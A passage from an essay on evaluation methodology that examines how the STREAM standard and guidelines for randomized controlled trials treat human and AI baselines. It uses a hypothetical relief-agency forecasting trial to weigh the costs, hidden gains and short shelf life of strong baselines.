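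For capability tests, STREAM's criteria cover the time, resources and incentives given to the human group, and the limits on the model's running time and output. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a poorly motivated human group sets the baseline too low and makes a model look more dangerous than it is. In one of their invented examples, a model averages 47.3% with the standard set-up and 63.7% with better scaffolding, more resources and the best of five answers. In another, human experts average 62%. If these were results on the same test, the set-up would determine whether the model scored above or below the experts.

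Guidelines 2 and 5 call for reporting effects in their original units, with the average, spread and number of people for each group. STREAM requires similar statistics for people and models, and a developer must include them in its own report even if someone else measured the human baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also provides a template for stating a result. For the relief agency, the statement would be something like "Among the agency's analysts, assignment to the full system instead of the plain model lowered the Brier score by 0.007 (95% interval −0.001 to 0.015) over the six months of the trial." The template has a place for the comparison but not for each group's score, so I would add "from 0.175 to 0.168".

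None of the three documents requires a strong baseline alongside the ordinary one, or an equal tuning budget for competing systems. STREAM assesses only the quality of reporting, so a developer could earn full marks by thoroughly describing a weak human baseline. Its baseline criteria don't cover when the people took the test, so an old result could pass too. McCaslin and colleagues say the standard isn't sufficient for uplift studies.

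There is also little evidence that following these documents improves evaluations. The 33 guidelines have not been tested in pilot studies or systematically reviewed by other researchers, as the paper acknowledges. The research organisation RAND released its interviews as a working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), which may not have been peer reviewed. Only one of the 16 practitioners worked at an AI company. STREAM received feedback from 23 experts, and five people tried an earlier version on two reports, but that trial tested whether the criteria were clear, not whether they led to better decisions.

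### Objections to strong baselines

Strong baselines can be expensive, both because experts cost money to recruit and because a smaller gap takes a larger study to detect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that some teams will struggle to meet its requirements, but cautions against meeting only some of them because a strength in one area can't make up for a flaw in another. That is too strict for baselines, since naming the comparison, publishing raw scores and calculating a base rate cost almost nothing and each helps on its own.

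Teams can also run the cheap comparisons first. If a system loses to the base rate or to an average of ten plain runs, they may not need to pay for a human panel. A pilot can save money too. Suppose the relief agency would pay for the full system only if it beat the plain model by at least 0.03. If a pilot with 100 questions found a gap of 0.005, the interval would run from about −0.015 to 0.025, which rules out a gap of 0.03. The agency could stop there if it had set this rule in advance.

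A strong baseline can also hide a useful gain. A rival seller could quote only the assistant's 0.007 lead over the plain model, even though analysts who currently work without AI would gain 0.032 from using it. As in the biology trials, an AI developer could make a model look safer by giving the control group a competitor's model.

The best protection is to use the strong baseline alongside the matching comparison, never in place of it. With raw scores for all three arms, readers can calculate whichever gap applies to them. A seller or developer can still describe the decision in a way that favours a convenient comparison, so when the result affects other people, someone without a stake in it should approve the choice of baseline before the test.

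The last objection is that strong baselines go out of date quickly. Metaculus's estimates imply that plain bots take about six to twelve months to match today's best scaffolds, so the relief agency's comparison of the two AI arms could be out of date within a year. Evaluators should give the date and exact model version, and say when they plan to repeat the test. The agency could rerun the two AI systems without analysts on new questions every few months, and repeat the full trial only if the gap between them changed substantially. These reruns wouldn't measure uplift, but they would show when the old result had become unreliable.

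Simple baselines go out of date more slowly. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 every year, although the questions may get easier or harder. Publishing every forecast also lets other people add baselines later. Dominus could calculate a price-copying score in 2026 for forecasts going back to 2024 because the Forecasting Research Institute had released its files. Readers of the relief agency's trial could likewise add market prices or a better statistical rule, but they couldn't reconstruct how the analysts would have done without AI unless the agency had run a no-AI arm.
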